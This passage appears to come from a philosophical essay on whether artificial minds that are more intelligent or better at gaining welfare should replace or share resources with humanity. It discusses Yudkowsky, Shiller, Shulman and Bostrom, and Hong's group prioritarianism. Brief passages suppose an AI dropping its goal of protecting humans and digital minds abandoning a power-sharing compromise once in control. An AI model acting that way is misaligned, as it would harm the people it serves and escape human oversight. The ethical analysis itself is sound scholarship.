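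Perfectionists can go further, because they don't need anyone to feel pleasure. But they disagree about why reason is good, which affects what they should think about machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) describes a tradition, going back to Aristotle, in which developing reason is good for humans because reason is essential to human nature. This doesn't directly imply that reasoning is good in a machine. Other perfectionists hold that great achievements in art and science have value beyond anything they do for human lives, so these perfectionists have much less reason to care who or what achieves them.

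If perfectionists also want to produce as much excellence as possible, humans may again be poor producers of it. The encyclopedia notes that a purely consequentialist perfectionism could in principle require sacrificing people with little potential for the sake of those with a great deal. An extreme version associated with Nietzsche counts only the excellence of a few great figures, such as Socrates or Goethe. A milder version counts everyone's achievements but gives extra weight to the greater ones. If a human achieves 10 units of excellence and an artificial mind achieves 100, the artificial mind is worth 10 humans when value equals excellence, and 100 humans when value is the square of excellence.

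Perfectionists can avoid this by insisting on respect for each being's capacity for excellence, which would forbid the sacrifice. They can also choose which goods to count. Hurka (2021) points out in *Perfectionism* that what the theory implies depends largely on which states it counts as good, and that a version that includes autonomy favours individual freedom. But a perfectionist who adds autonomy or respect to protect humans is no longer relying on the value of intelligence.

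The British philosopher W. D. Ross gave knowledge a more modest place. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross*, he listed four things as good in themselves: virtue, knowledge, justice and pleasure. He thought knowing general principles was better than knowing isolated facts, as the AI that maximises intelligence would. But he ranked virtue infinitely higher than knowledge, so no discovery could make up for a torturer's vice. The entry calls this ranking too rigid, since it means that no amount of pleasure could outweigh even a tiny amount of virtue. Ross also considered knowledge a state of mind. If he was right, an AI that turned stars into a perfect archive would add no knowledge to the universe unless it had a mind.

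### A civilisation with nobody in it

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the hardest case for anyone who values intelligence alone. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he imagined "a Disneyland with no children", an advanced society full of structures more intricate and intelligent than anything on Earth today. Nobody in it is conscious or has any welfare that matters morally.

Bostrom thought that competition could produce an economy that keeps growing with nobody to benefit. *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading guide to his book, explains that artificial minds might lose consciousness, or the capacity for valuable experiences, if minds without these were better at earning wages. Such minds could then replace humans. The guide also includes the view of the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks people are too quick to dislike a future of emulations, which are minds copied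 from human brains. He compares these people to parents who disown their children for betraying the family's values. This may be a fair criticism of those who object to strange descendants, but it doesn't apply to Bostrom's society, because nobody in it can feel anything.

A perfectionist who values achievement wherever it occurs could say that this society is still better than dead rock, since it might prove wonderful theorems and build beautiful cities. But its inventions would have no users, and its discoveries would satisfy nobody's curiosity. Suppose two versions of the society are alike except that one has proved a deep theorem. If intelligence is good in itself, that version should be better. Some people may think it is, but it is hard to feel strongly about the difference, and much easier to care whether one person in the real world understands the proof.

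The case for intelligence is stronger when the intelligent being is conscious. Moore's comparison between mere pleasure and pleasure with knowledge suggests that most people would rather understand the world than be equally happy and ignorant. So intelligence may be good as part of a conscious life without being good on its own. If so, an unfeeling AI's greater skill at prediction gives us no reason to let it replace us, though a conscious AI could still have a better life than ours.

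Tegmark thinks that a universe without consciousness has no meaning, on most reasonable definitions of meaning. But he doubts that we should want as much consciousness as possible, and asks whether 10 billion people in unbearable suffering would be better than 9 billion happy ones.

### The fragility of value

Simple goals may keep failing because what we care about is complex. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, claiming that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals in detail, along with the standards people use to revise those morals.

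He gives three examples of minds that have almost all of our values but lack one. A mind that never gets bored finds the best experience it can and repeats it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings we enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has made a great discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. A third mind values everything we do except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. (Yudkowsky admits that he isn't sure this last mind is possible.)

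Yudkowsky argues that a very intelligent being would not necessarily find endless repetition pointless, because human boredom is a quirk of evolution. It makes us want something new even when we have no further use for it. Someone who only wanted good dinners would try new restaurants until the chance of finding a better one no longer justified the risk of a bad meal, and would then eat at the same place forever. He thinks most possible minds would treat everything this way.

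Yudkowsky's critics often call this narrow-minded and say they would welcome a galaxy of strange beings with values unlike ours. Yudkowsky says he would too, and that the future will look like that if things go well. But people who imagine such a galaxy usually picture conscious beings who enjoy their lives, learn and choose freely, and do not merely repeat themselves. These are human standards, and an AI that aimed only to make paperclips would not meet them by accident.

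How much is lost when one value goes missing depends on how the values combine. Suppose a future scores 1 on each of five values, and then one score drops to 0. The future keeps four fifths of its value if we add the scores, but nothing if we multiply them. Yudkowsky says that losing certain values leaves nothing, which fits multiplication. Multiplication seems right for consciousness, because without it the other values may have nobody to matter to, but it is much more doubtful for boredom. On the total view, a universe that endlessly repeats the best experience could be the best possible one, and even the Saturation View gives it some value.

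Özkural wrote partly in reply to Yudkowsky, who he thought had too much faith in humanity. He argued that human preferences contradict one another and that most people have many wrong and harmful ideas about ethics, so an AI trained on the world at large would only be worse. Greedy people could also easily exploit a powerful AI that served humans, he argued. He asked how we can depend on human values if they are so fragile. He thought greater intelligence should help an agent learn about ethics and choose better goals.

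His question rests partly on a misunderstanding of the claim. Yudkowsky meant that a small omission can ruin the result, just as dialling a phone number with one wrong digit doesn't reach somebody similar. He didn't mean that people hold their values weakly. The complaint about contradictions is stronger. If people disagree about what matters, someone has to decide whose values will shape the future, and appealing to human morals in general doesn't settle that. Yudkowsky includes the standards people use to criticise their own morals, which may resolve some disagreements, but people differ about those standards too.

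It is less clear that intelligence would correct an AI's ethics. Tegmark gives one reason to expect its goals to change. If people told an AI to get as many souls as possible into heaven, it might start by encouraging compassion and churchgoing, then discover that souls do not exist. It would need a new goal, but the discovery would not determine which one. Tegmark also compares an AI's original goal to the one evolution gave us, to pass on our genes, which we understand but defeat with contraceptives. A more intelligent AI might find the goal of protecting humans just as unimportant. Similarly, the AI that tortures people for knowledge could learn everything ever written about why torture is wrong without changing its goal.

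Özkural's own examples also count against him. We recognise the failures of his goals because we dislike torture, waste and endless copies of the same mind, and he repairs the goals by adding things people already value, such as variety, freedom and fairness. Some of these values may not be uniquely human. Any social animal that evolved elsewhere might come to dislike pain and care about its companions, so Yudkowsky probably goes too far when he says the standard for improvement exists only in our brains. But making an AI more intelligent would not by itself give it that standard.

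Even if Yudkowsky is right, his argument supports preserving human values more directly than it supports preserving humans. It gives us reason to reject a universe of paperclips, and probably one of identical small minds, but not one in which conscious, curious and affectionate artificial minds had inherited the best of what we care about and no humans were left. Someone who objects to that future needs a further reason to preserve humans themselves.

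## Shiller's proposal that humans make way for better successors

Some philosophers would welcome a future in which happy and affectionate artificial minds flourish and no humans are left. Derek Shiller argues in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that once we can design beings with much better lives than ours, we should let humanity die out and leave them our resources. He sees something selfish in the fear that machines might take our place.

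### The argument

Shiller assumes that we will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant trait that natural minds have, including consciousness, emotion, creativity and free will. These minds could fall in love or write novels about self-doubt. He also assumes that it will be comparatively easy to leave out our defects, since a designer would not have to copy them. Evolution shaped human bodies for survival, not welfare, so we age, fall ill, want things we can't have and treat one another cruelly.

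His argument can be set out in seven steps:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural minds in every morally relevant way we choose.
2. It will be comparatively easy to create them without human vices and ailments.
3. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and effort that support humans could support artificial beings with significantly better lives, and do so more efficiently.
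4. We should not improve our own welfare at a far greater cost to future generations, even if our choice affects who will exist. (Shiller calls this the Future Nonmaleficence Principle.)
5. If we accept that principle, we should also accept the Future Beneficence Principle: we should greatly improve the welfare of future generations when it costs us comparatively little, even if our choice affects who will exist.
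6. Humanity could die out at comparatively little cost to the people alive at the time.
7. So once such beings are possible, we should engineer the extinction of humanity and devote its resources to creating and sustaining them.

Shiller calls the conclusion the Artificial Replacement Thesis. It parallels a principle in medical ethics, procreative beneficence, which the philosopher Julian Savulescu proposed in 2001. Savulescu held that people choosing among the children they could have, for example through genetic testing, should select the one they expect to have the best life. Shiller sees no reason to restrict the choice to biological children, because he thinks that if an artificial child would have a better life, it doesn't matter morally that it is made of silicon. He relies on his own principle because Savulescu's covers only the next generation, while the benefits of replacement would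 extend to all later generations.

### From not harming to benefiting

Step 5, the most original part of the argument, depends on the non-identity problem. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or so the people alive are entirely different from those who would otherwise have existed. If we burn fuel recklessly, the people who later suffer from the heat would not have existed had we been careful. As long as their lives are worth living, we have not made them worse off. Most people still think we should not burn fuel recklessly, and Shiller's principle of nonmaleficence expresses that judgement.

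He then argues that anyone who accepts this principle will find it hard to reject the other. Suppose one policy leads to a population with a welfare of 60, and another leads to a population of the same size, made up of different people, with a welfare of 80. Choosing the first policy lowers nobody's welfare, because the people at 60 would not otherwise exist. The only possible objection is that it produces less welfare than we could have produced. The same objection applies when we decline to benefit the future.

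Shiller gives three reasons to doubt the view that harming the future means making it worse than its present course, and that we have no duty to make it better than that. He doubts that the future has such a course when it depends so heavily on what we choose. He also doubts that doing harm is worse in itself than allowing it. Finally, he argues that nearly every important policy will have both good and bad effects on the far future, so if only the bad effects counted, we might not be allowed to do anything.

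### What Shiller does and does not propose

The proposal is less sinister than the word "engineer" suggests. Shiller rules out imposing extinction on anyone against their wishes, and nobody would have to commit suicide. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be much smaller than the one before. If each generation were half the size of the last, a population of 8 billion would fall to about 8 million after ten generations and to one person after about 33.

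Shiller claims only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" to do as a species. He leaves open how strong our reason to do it is, and he doesn't say that we have an obligation. He allows that we might do nothing wrong by carrying on as we are, since a right to reproductive autonomy may permit people to have whatever kind of children they like.

These concessions make the proposal easier to accept but harder to carry out. If even a small minority kept having large families, humanity would not die out. Without force, extinction would require almost everyone, over many generations, to agree to give up something many of them want very much.

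Shiller's argument depends entirely on welfare. He expects the successors to be intelligent, but intelligence matters only if it makes their lives better, and beings with simpler minds would be better successors if their lives went better still. He discusses variety only when answering an objection. The argument also doesn't require humans to degenerate. It would still apply if they were healthier and kinder than ever, as long as something else could live much better on the same resources.

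Shiller also mentions a stronger thesis, which he considers about as plausible, that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth to make room for artificial creatures. He points to the immense suffering of wild animals. By the same reasoning, if the successors discovered how to make beings with much better lives than their own, they too should step aside, and so should whatever replaced them, until nobody could design a significantly better life.

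### Three objections that Shiller answers

Some people think our imperfections make our lives better, because it may be valuable to achieve difficult things and nothing is difficult for a being that can't fail. Shiller agrees that a life without obstacles might be happy but meaningless. But he thinks it very unlikely that humans have just the right amount of misery. We don't think ourselves lucky to be cruel or prone to cancer, and we don't teach our children to be bad with money so that they will appreciate financial security. If some imperfections are good, we can also give them to our successors. We could design creatures that die, gamble or keep failing to find love because of their own insecurities. They could have the lifespan that is best for them, which is unlikely to be exactly the human one.

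This is a good answer to the claim that our own flaws are ideal, but the idea that a designer would know which flaws to include is less convincing. Parents often misjudge how much difficulty will help a child, and the designer would be deciding for an entire civilisation.

Another objection is that we could use medicine and genetic engineering to improve humans instead. Shiller replies that it will probably be easier to start from scratch. Our bodies weren't designed to be easy to repair, and our traits come from such complex interactions between genes and environment that removing one fault may cause a worse one. Even perfect humans would need food and a lot of space, while artificial beings that needed neither could make the same resources go much further. This shows how demanding the argument is, since humans could live ideal lives and still be expected to make way because they use too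 much land.

The final objection is that humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and blue whales do. Shiller accepts that filling the Earth with identical artificial creatures would be a loss, however happy they were. But he thinks artificial beings could be far more varied than humans, who mostly share the same bodies, goals and interests. Even if natural diversity matters more than artificial diversity, he points out, humans have been terrible for it, and a well-off artificial population could use part of the Earth and let the rest return to nature. He adds that it may be unfair to create beings with worse lives just to make the world more diverse, and notes that we can value disabled people without thinking it permissible to cause disabilities.

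If diversity is a reason for the human species to survive, Shiller would keep a token number of people in small communities. Diversity, like variety in general, then justifies preserving only a few humans, not humanity as it exists today.

Shiller recognises that readers may take the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, and he suggests three ways to do so. First, they could deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had. He finds this reasonable but precarious, because it leaves the moral question unanswered if the technology turns out to work. Second, they could hold that humans have some value that nothing else could replace. This might be their naturalness, which artificial beings lack by definition, but he thinks giving it so much importance would be arbitrary. Third, they could say that we owe very little to future generations, which he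 considers extreme.

### Would anyone have a complaint?

If we keep having human children, the artificial beings we might have created will never exist, so it is hard to see how we could have wronged them. In *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns examined a similar question using contractualism, the view that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. She considered four reasons why human extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argued that contractualists can accept only the last two.

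On her view, a voluntary and painless extinction would not be wrong, but the missing lives of artificial beings would not give us a reason to bring it about. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply to her that merely possible people could have a claim to exist. If they are right, possible artificial minds might have such a claim too, but so might the possible humans who would never be born if we were replaced. Shiller would then have to show that the artificial minds' claims are stronger.

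Philosophers also still dispute the related view that it is bad to create miserable lives but not good to create happy ones. Shiller cites the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who has given several arguments against it. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, examines the two of these arguments she considers most compelling and concludes that neither succeeds.

Shiller can reply that he never said anyone would be wronged. If one future would be much better and would require little sacrifice from us, we may have a reason to choose it even if the alternative would wrong nobody. The climate example seems to show that most people already accept such reasons.

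But the climate example has another explanation. Perhaps everyone has a right to tolerable living conditions, and we violate that right when we leave people a ruined planet, even if their lives are still worth living. Ordinary human children would have no such complaint about being born in place of artificial ones. Someone who holds this view can consistently accept the Future Nonmaleficence Principle, at least for serious harms, and reject the Future Beneficence Principle. They would still need to say how to judge policies with mixed effects.

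The comparison with Savulescu has a similar gap. His principle covers which child people should have, but not how many. Shiller's point about efficiency may concern numbers too, because if artificial beings need fewer resources, more of them can exist. To the extent that the case for replacement depends on those extra lives, it faces the difficulties of the total view. The case is stronger if it assumes equal numbers of humans and artificial beings and depends only on how well each of them lives.

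### The cost to the last generations

Shiller says that the last humans need not feel lonely or despair, because they would have one another and their artificial progeny. He also cites Lenman's *On becoming extinct* (2002) for the claim that humanity ending sooner rather than later is not bad in itself.

James Lenman argues that humans will die out eventually whatever we do, and that from an impersonal standpoint it makes no obvious difference when. We call it tragic when a person dies young because a human life has a normal shape. Lenman thinks the history of our species has no such shape, so today could look like humanity's childhood or its old age, depending on how long humans last.

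Toby Handfield, in *A good exit*, supports this with two imaginary histories of our species. In one, our species has the population of New York and survives for a fairly short time. In the other, it has the population of Swindon, a much smaller English town, and survives far longer. Each life in one history corresponds to an equally good life in the other, so the only difference is how the lives are spread over time. Handfield sees no reason to prefer the longer history.

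This helps Shiller only up to a point. Lenman also thought that people have good personal reasons to want successors. He compared our dismay about imminent extinction to that of a couple who had planned to have children and find that they can't. Much of what we work for will succeed only if later people carry it on. Similarly, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler thought that our lives would lose much of their value if we learned that everyone would die in a disaster 30 days after our own deaths, or that all humans had become infertile, even though neither would shorten our lives.

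Handfield expresses the idea in a simple formula. If there are n generations in all, the welfare of generation i is

w_i(n) = p_i + s_i(n)

where p_i stands for the private goods that the generation produces and enjoys itself, and s_i(n) for the shared goods it gets when later generations continue its projects. Suppose the last human generation has private goods worth 70, and would have shared goods worth 30 if others took up its work. If nobody does, its welfare falls from 100 to 70.

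Artificial successors might prevent this loss. Handfield says that cultural continuity matters, not biological descent, though he assumes that no other species will continue our culture. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, argues that artificial beings could continue it, perhaps better than our biological descendants, because they would be less fragile and could survive long journeys through space. He repeats Scheffler's test with an entirely artificial next generation that shares our values. He thinks we would feel much the same despair if a disaster were to destroy them 30 days after our deaths, which suggests that they would have given our lives the same support.

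Danaher's argument works only if the successors are fairly similar to us. He wants their abilities to be within the human range or slightly beyond it, so that they still care about our projects. Shiller wants them to have the best lives possible, which might have nothing to do with human music, science or politics. The more the successors' lives differ from ours, the more the last humans stand to lose. Danaher also suggests that people keep having biological children while they create successors.

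*Unfinished Business* develops a suggestion by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett that early extinction would be unfortunate because humanity would leave important business unfinished. If all that matters is that someone completes a theory of physics, artificial physicists could do that. But no one else can fulfill many of the things people hope for, such as having grandchildren, on their behalf. Shiller's proposal would be a large sacrifice for people who want biological children and a small one for people who don't.

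### A bias or a reason

Shiller regards our attachment to our own species as understandable but suspect. He notes that similar attachments bias us in favour of our own sex, race or subculture, and he asks readers to set such biases aside.

Finneron-Burns, in *'Humanity'* (2024), argues that our attachment to our own kind can matter. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord define humanity broadly enough to include some non-human descendants, so suitable artificial successors would count as a continuation of humanity on their definitions. Finneron-Burns thinks people who value only reason, culture and flourishing have trouble resisting Shiller's conclusion. To resist it, she draws on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters from the point of view of the cosmos and what matters to us. Whether humans or robots write the symphonies may not matter in cosmic terms, but it matters to us because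 we feel kinship with other humans. She concludes that a future of intelligent machines without humans would be no better than extinction.

That conclusion goes too far. Kinship may give us a reason to want humans to continue, but the machines' joys would matter to them, and it is hard to believe that a universe full of happy beings is no better than an empty one just because none of them is related to us. Lavazza and Vilaça take the more moderate position that we should create robotic successors to preserve human values if our extinction becomes inevitable, but should not hasten it on the grounds that we are imperfect.

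A different reason to keep humanity is that we often value particular things without wanting to replace them with the best possible thing. Finneron-Burns discusses the philosopher Johann Frick, who thinks humanity is valuable for its own sake and that we can cherish such a thing without wanting more of it. She gives the example of the Great Sphinx of Giza, which we can want to preserve without wanting to build others. We also wouldn't demolish it so that an architect could build a finer one on the same site. If humanity is valuable in this way, something else being better isn't enough to justify replacing it.

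Shiller's token communities may not satisfy this reason, because Frick wants humanity to survive in a flourishing state. Finneron-Burns doubts that a man and a woman who could barely keep themselves alive would count as the survival of humanity in any sense worth caring about. A few million people with their own cities and universities might well count. Frick's view could therefore justify keeping far more humans than Shiller has in mind, but perhaps far fewer than there are now.

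Whether the attachment is a bias may depend on who would lose by it. A father who saves for his daughter's education, and not for that of a happier child next door, isn't biased against the neighbour, though he would be biased if he were a judge and ruled in his daughter's favour. Racial prejudice is wrong largely because it denies people what they are due. If possible artificial minds have no claim to exist, people who choose to have human children deny those minds nothing. Once conscious artificial minds exist, they will have interests, and refusing them resources merely because they aren't human would be much closer to the prejudice Shiller describes. But welfare would not automatically settle such a conflict in the machines' favour, and Hong, discussed below, argues from welfare against replacement.

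## Minds that gain more from the same resources: what share humans would keep

Utilitarianism is the theory that people should always produce as much total welfare as they can. Robert Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, objected that it has unacceptable implications if there could be "utility monsters", beings who gain enormously more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. If a person loses 50 units of welfare by being eaten and the monster gains 5,000, each death raises the total, so utilitarianism seems to require feeding everyone to the monster.

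He also asked whether it would be all right to kill someone and immediately create another person who would be as happy as the victim would have been. Total welfare would stay the same, so a utilitarian needs some other reason to object.

Parfit found it hard to imagine a life millions of times more worth living than the best human lives. In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell agrees, and suspects that readers of Nozick's utility monster case picture a being only somewhat happier than themselves. They rightly refuse to sacrifice everyone to it, but a utilitarian would refuse too. Chappell then imagines a monster that cannot die and suffers terribly at every moment. An amount of unowned resources that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this monster a year of agony. Chappell thinks the monster should get all the unowned resources. If he is right, one individual's interests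 can outweigh everyone else's, and Nozick's case may seem repugnant mainly because the monster in it is already well off.

That defence is less useful when the monster is a whole population, because we don't have to imagine a single life of incredible bliss if the same resources could support either one happy human or a thousand other happy minds.

### How digital minds could gain more

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, argue that technology could make Nozick's thought experiment real. They use the term super-beneficiary for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into welfare. (A being whose interests count for more because of its higher moral status is a different case, discussed below.) They describe nine ways in which digital minds might do better than humans:

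- They could copy themselves quickly, until they ran out of hardware.
- They could live more cheaply, without food, housing or medicine.
- They could run faster, perhaps fitting thousands of years of experience into one calendar year.
- They could spend more of their time happy, because boredom and tolerance need not dull their pleasures.
- They could feel more intense pleasure than any human brain can produce.
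- They could have preferences that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish for there to be at least fourteen stars.
- They could have stronger preferences than humans do.
- They could have more of the things that some philosophers count as part of a good life whatever anyone feels about them, such as knowledge, achievement and friendship.
- They could be much larger or smaller than human minds, if another size produces more welfare for its cost.

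The argument about intense pleasure draws on evolution. An animal can lose all its chances of reproducing by staying in a fire for a few moments, but no single meal or mating improves those chances nearly as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures, and someone designing a mind could correct the imbalance.

Some of the nine are doubtful. Running faster takes more hardware, so it mainly lets a single mind keep turning money into more life after a human would have run out of useful things to buy. It may not even do that. Mogensen argues in *Welfare and felt duration* (2023) that no plausible account of subjective time that we know of makes it determine how much an experience matters. Shulman and Bostrom admit that comparing the strength of different beings' preferences needs a common scale, which standard decision theory doesn't supply. Many people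 will also doubt that a mind lives well just because it wants fourteen stars to exist and they do.

Shulman and Bostrom reply that with so many routes to gaining more from the same resources, at least one is likely to work. That is reasonable if the minds in question have welfare at all. Needing fewer resources to live could make a large difference by itself. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. But if welfare requires feeling and digital minds feel nothing, nearly all the routes would fail together.

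In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked experts to estimate what share of all digital welfare, ten years after the first digital mind, would belong to minds with over 1,000 times a human's capacity for welfare. The median answer was 7.5% and the most common was zero. Some experts doubted that welfare grows in step with computing power, and some doubted that "1,000 times" means anything here. The question did not cover another kind of super-beneficiary, a mind that has an ordinary capacity for welfare but needs very few resources to run.

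### A split that leaves both sides rich

Shulman and Bostrom separate whether to create super-beneficiaries from how to treat them once they exist. Someone who thinks we have no duty to create happy people can decline to create them, perhaps for fear of the claims they would have on us. But once they exist, they have interests like anyone else, and the lack of a duty to create them is no reason to disregard those interests.

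Ordinary principles might then ruin humans, even without utility monsters or killing. Suppose a government pays everyone the same basic income, and digital minds qualify. If they multiply quickly, an equal payment soon falls below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead spends its money wherever it does the most good, it might give a digital mind another year of life rather than a human another day. Digital minds could also outvote humans by an enormous majority.

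Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. On the total view, C is about 99.99% as good as B. They think C might also be at least 90% as good as A by ordinary human standards, because digital minds could make the world much richer. If the economy grew to a million times its present size, 0.01% of it would be 100 times all the resources people have now. In an economy of today's size, the same share would support only about 800,000 people at present standards.

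People can accept the compromise without first agreeing about ethics. But a follower of the total view still ranks B first, and the digital minds might abandon the compromise once in control. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds who want to uphold it, but leave open whether it is fair to design minds to consent. They compare humans in such a world to minorities that are expensive to support, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

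### Ten super-beneficiaries for one human

Frank Hong (2024) argues in *Group prioritarianism* that humans should keep a share of resources because the world is better that way, not just as a compromise. He assumes for the sake of argument that only welfare has value and that people should always do what has the best results. He doesn't think these assumptions are obviously true, but he wants to show that people who hold them can also oppose replacing humanity.

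Hong assumes that the resources that support one happy human could support ten super-beneficiaries, each with 100 times as much welfare. Under the principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, swapping the human for those ten always makes the world better. A world of 100 humans allows 100 such swaps. If every swap is an improvement, the final world, with 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans, is the best in the sequence.

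The table shows how four of the views described earlier rank these worlds if each human has a welfare of 50 and each super-beneficiary has 5,000.

| View | 100 humans | After one swap | After 100 swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5,000 | 54,950 | 5,000,000 |
| Average | 50 | about 504 | 5,000 |
| Prioritarian (sum of square roots) | about 707 | about 1,407 | about 70,711 |
| Critical-level (threshold of 3) | 4,700 | 54,623 | 4,997,000 |

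All four accept every swap. A prioritarian might even ignore any welfare above the human maximum, but ten beings at that maximum would still count for more than one. A critical-level view rejects the swap only if its threshold is above 5,550. With a threshold that high, every life in the table would make the world worse, so the best outcome would be an empty world.

A strict person-affecting view blocks the argument. On that view, creating ten super-beneficiaries instead of a future human is no improvement, because it benefits nobody who would otherwise have existed. But the view also gives no reason to prefer the human, so it doesn't provide what Hong wants, which is a theory on which a world with only super-beneficiaries is worse than one they share with humans.

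### Group prioritarianism

Ordinary prioritarians give extra weight to individuals who are badly off, while Hong gives it to groups that have little welfare in total. In one of his examples, a nature reserve would give 100 polar bears 5 units of welfare each per year, and a mall on the same land would give 1,000 people 1 unit each but wipe out the bears. The mall would produce twice as much welfare, but many people would choose the reserve. Hong suggests that they care about fairness between groups.

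For humans and super-beneficiaries, the formula is

O = g(w_s) + g(w_h)

where w_s is the total welfare of the super-beneficiaries, w_h is the total welfare of the humans, and O is how good the world is. The function g always rises but flattens out as it does (mathematicians call it concave), so further welfare adds less when a group already has a lot.

To find the best split, suppose humans get x per cent of all resources and super-beneficiaries get the rest. In convenient units, w_h is x and w_s is 1,000(100 − x). If g is the square root, we want the largest value of

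√(1,000(100 − x)) + √x

The split is best when a little more for either group would do the same amount of good. If x is the percentage of resources that goes to humans, this happens when 100 − x = 1,000x, so x is 100/1,001, or about 0.1%. If the other group's advantage is 10,000-fold, humans get about 0.01%, the figure in Shulman and Bostrom's policy C.

If g is a logarithm, each group instead gets half. The logarithm of 1,000(100 − x) is the logarithm of 1,000 plus the logarithm of 100 − x. The first part is the same whatever the split, so the super-beneficiaries' advantage does not affect the split, and would not even if they were a million times as efficient as humans.

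Other curves give other shares:

| Curve g(w) | Human share, 1,000-fold advantage | Human share, 10,000-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| w to the power 3/4 | one part in a billion | one part in a trillion |
| Square root of w | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Fourth root of w | 9.1% | 4.4% |
| Logarithm of w | 50% | 50% |
| −1/w | 96.9% | 99.0% |

Hong chose the square root because it is simple, and he found it striking that it reproduced Shulman and Bostrom's estimate. But the match means little, because the square root can give humans almost any small share, depending on the advantage assumed. An advantage of 10,000 gives 0.01%.

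Choosing a curve means choosing how much total welfare to give up for the sake of the human group. With a 1,000-fold advantage, using the square root gives up about 0.1% of the possible total, and using the logarithm gives up about half. The idea that only welfare matters doesn't determine which curve is right. Ordinary prioritarians have to choose a curve too, but they can test it on familiar cases, such as whether to help a sick child or a healthy one. Few people have firm intuitions about trading the welfare of one entire kind of mind for that of another.

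The square root also protects humanity only weakly. If humans died out and super-beneficiaries took their 0.1%, the value of the world would fall by 0.05%. Hong assumes we know the super-beneficiaries have all this welfare, but slight uncertainty about the size of their advantage or the effects of a policy could easily matter more than a difference that small.

The curves most generous to humans have their own problem, which Hong illustrates with two groups. The Few are a handful of extremely happy royals, and the Masses are an astronomical number of people whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose we can either double the welfare of all the Masses or create one more royal with a merely decent life. If g flattens sharply enough, creating the royal counts as better. The square root and the logarithm avoid this result unless the new royal would at least double the Few's total welfare, but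 −1/w does not. Hong suggests either measuring each group's welfare with Hurka's variable-value view or accepting the conclusion. He points out that insects could regard themselves as the Masses and us as the Few, so a rule that always favoured the Masses might give them everything we have.

### Which groups count

Hong's theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism if each mind is its own group, and the total view if all minds belong to one group. Both views accept Beneficent Replacement, so Hong's theory protects humans only if they count as a group and the super-beneficiaries belong to another.

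As a rough test, Hong proposes that a group matters if belonging to it helps to explain a very large difference in welfare. Humans and super-beneficiaries easily pass. He doesn't make this a requirement, because he thinks humans would also deserve some priority if they were a minority among AIs no happier than them. He rejects contrived groups, such as everyone with exactly as much welfare as Bob, because nobody thinks a benefit does more good just because it goes to a member of that group.

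In an earlier draft, posted under the initials FSH, Hong doubted that anyone could find a good general rule for picking out groups. In both versions he argues that the theory can do without one. The philosopher David Lewis explained claims about what would have happened by comparing possible worlds by how similar they are to ours, and he used our judgements about those claims to decide which worlds count as similar. Hong likewise uses our judgements about fair distribution to decide which groups count. This is a reasonable way to build a theory, but it won't persuade someone who doesn't already think humanity deserves a share.

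The number of groups affects humanity's share as much as the curve does. Hong puts all super-beneficiaries in one group, but Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. If each of 99 kinds of digital mind formed its own group, the logarithm would give each the same share as humanity, leaving humans with 1%. With nine groups of humans and one of super-beneficiaries, humans would get 90%. In reply to a related worry, Hong argues that we couldn't put every new super-beneficiary in its own group, because we would have to treat each group completely differently. Even if this rules out millions of groups, it doesn't rule out giving each of 99 kinds of digital mind its own.

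### Why a group should count apart from its members

Counting groups separately can make dividing people look good. Suppose a society with a total welfare of 1,000 slightly oppresses bald people, who become a distinct group with 499 units while everyone else has 500 in total. The formula's result rises from about 31.6, the square root of 1,000, to about 44.7, the sum of the square roots of 499 and 500, so the oppression seems to count as an improvement.

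Hong avoids this by adopting the Strong Group-Affecting Principle. Under this principle, worlds that contain different groups are incomparable: neither is better, and they aren't equally good. Oppressing bald people then doesn't make the world better, but Hong admits that it doesn't make the world worse either, which is a serious drawback for a theory based on fairness.

The principle also means that we have no reason to create super-beneficiaries, since a world with only humans is incomparable with one that has both. But a world where the two groups live together is comparable with one where super-beneficiaries have replaced humans, because the human group has existed in both. Hong's theory ranks the shared world higher, which gives him an answer to Shiller's argument for making way for better successors, at least when sharing is possible. If people could only choose between staying as they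 are and being replaced, the two futures would be incomparable, and the theory would give no reason to reject replacement.

Hong counts past welfare as part of a group's total, to explain why a group might be owed reparations even after its members have caught up. This could weaken humanity's claim. With the square root and a 1,000-fold advantage, the best share for future humans would be zero if past humans had already enjoyed as much welfare as future humans could get from 0.1% of the remaining resources. Past human welfare is too small to matter when dividing a galaxy's resources, but it might matter when dividing a single planet's.

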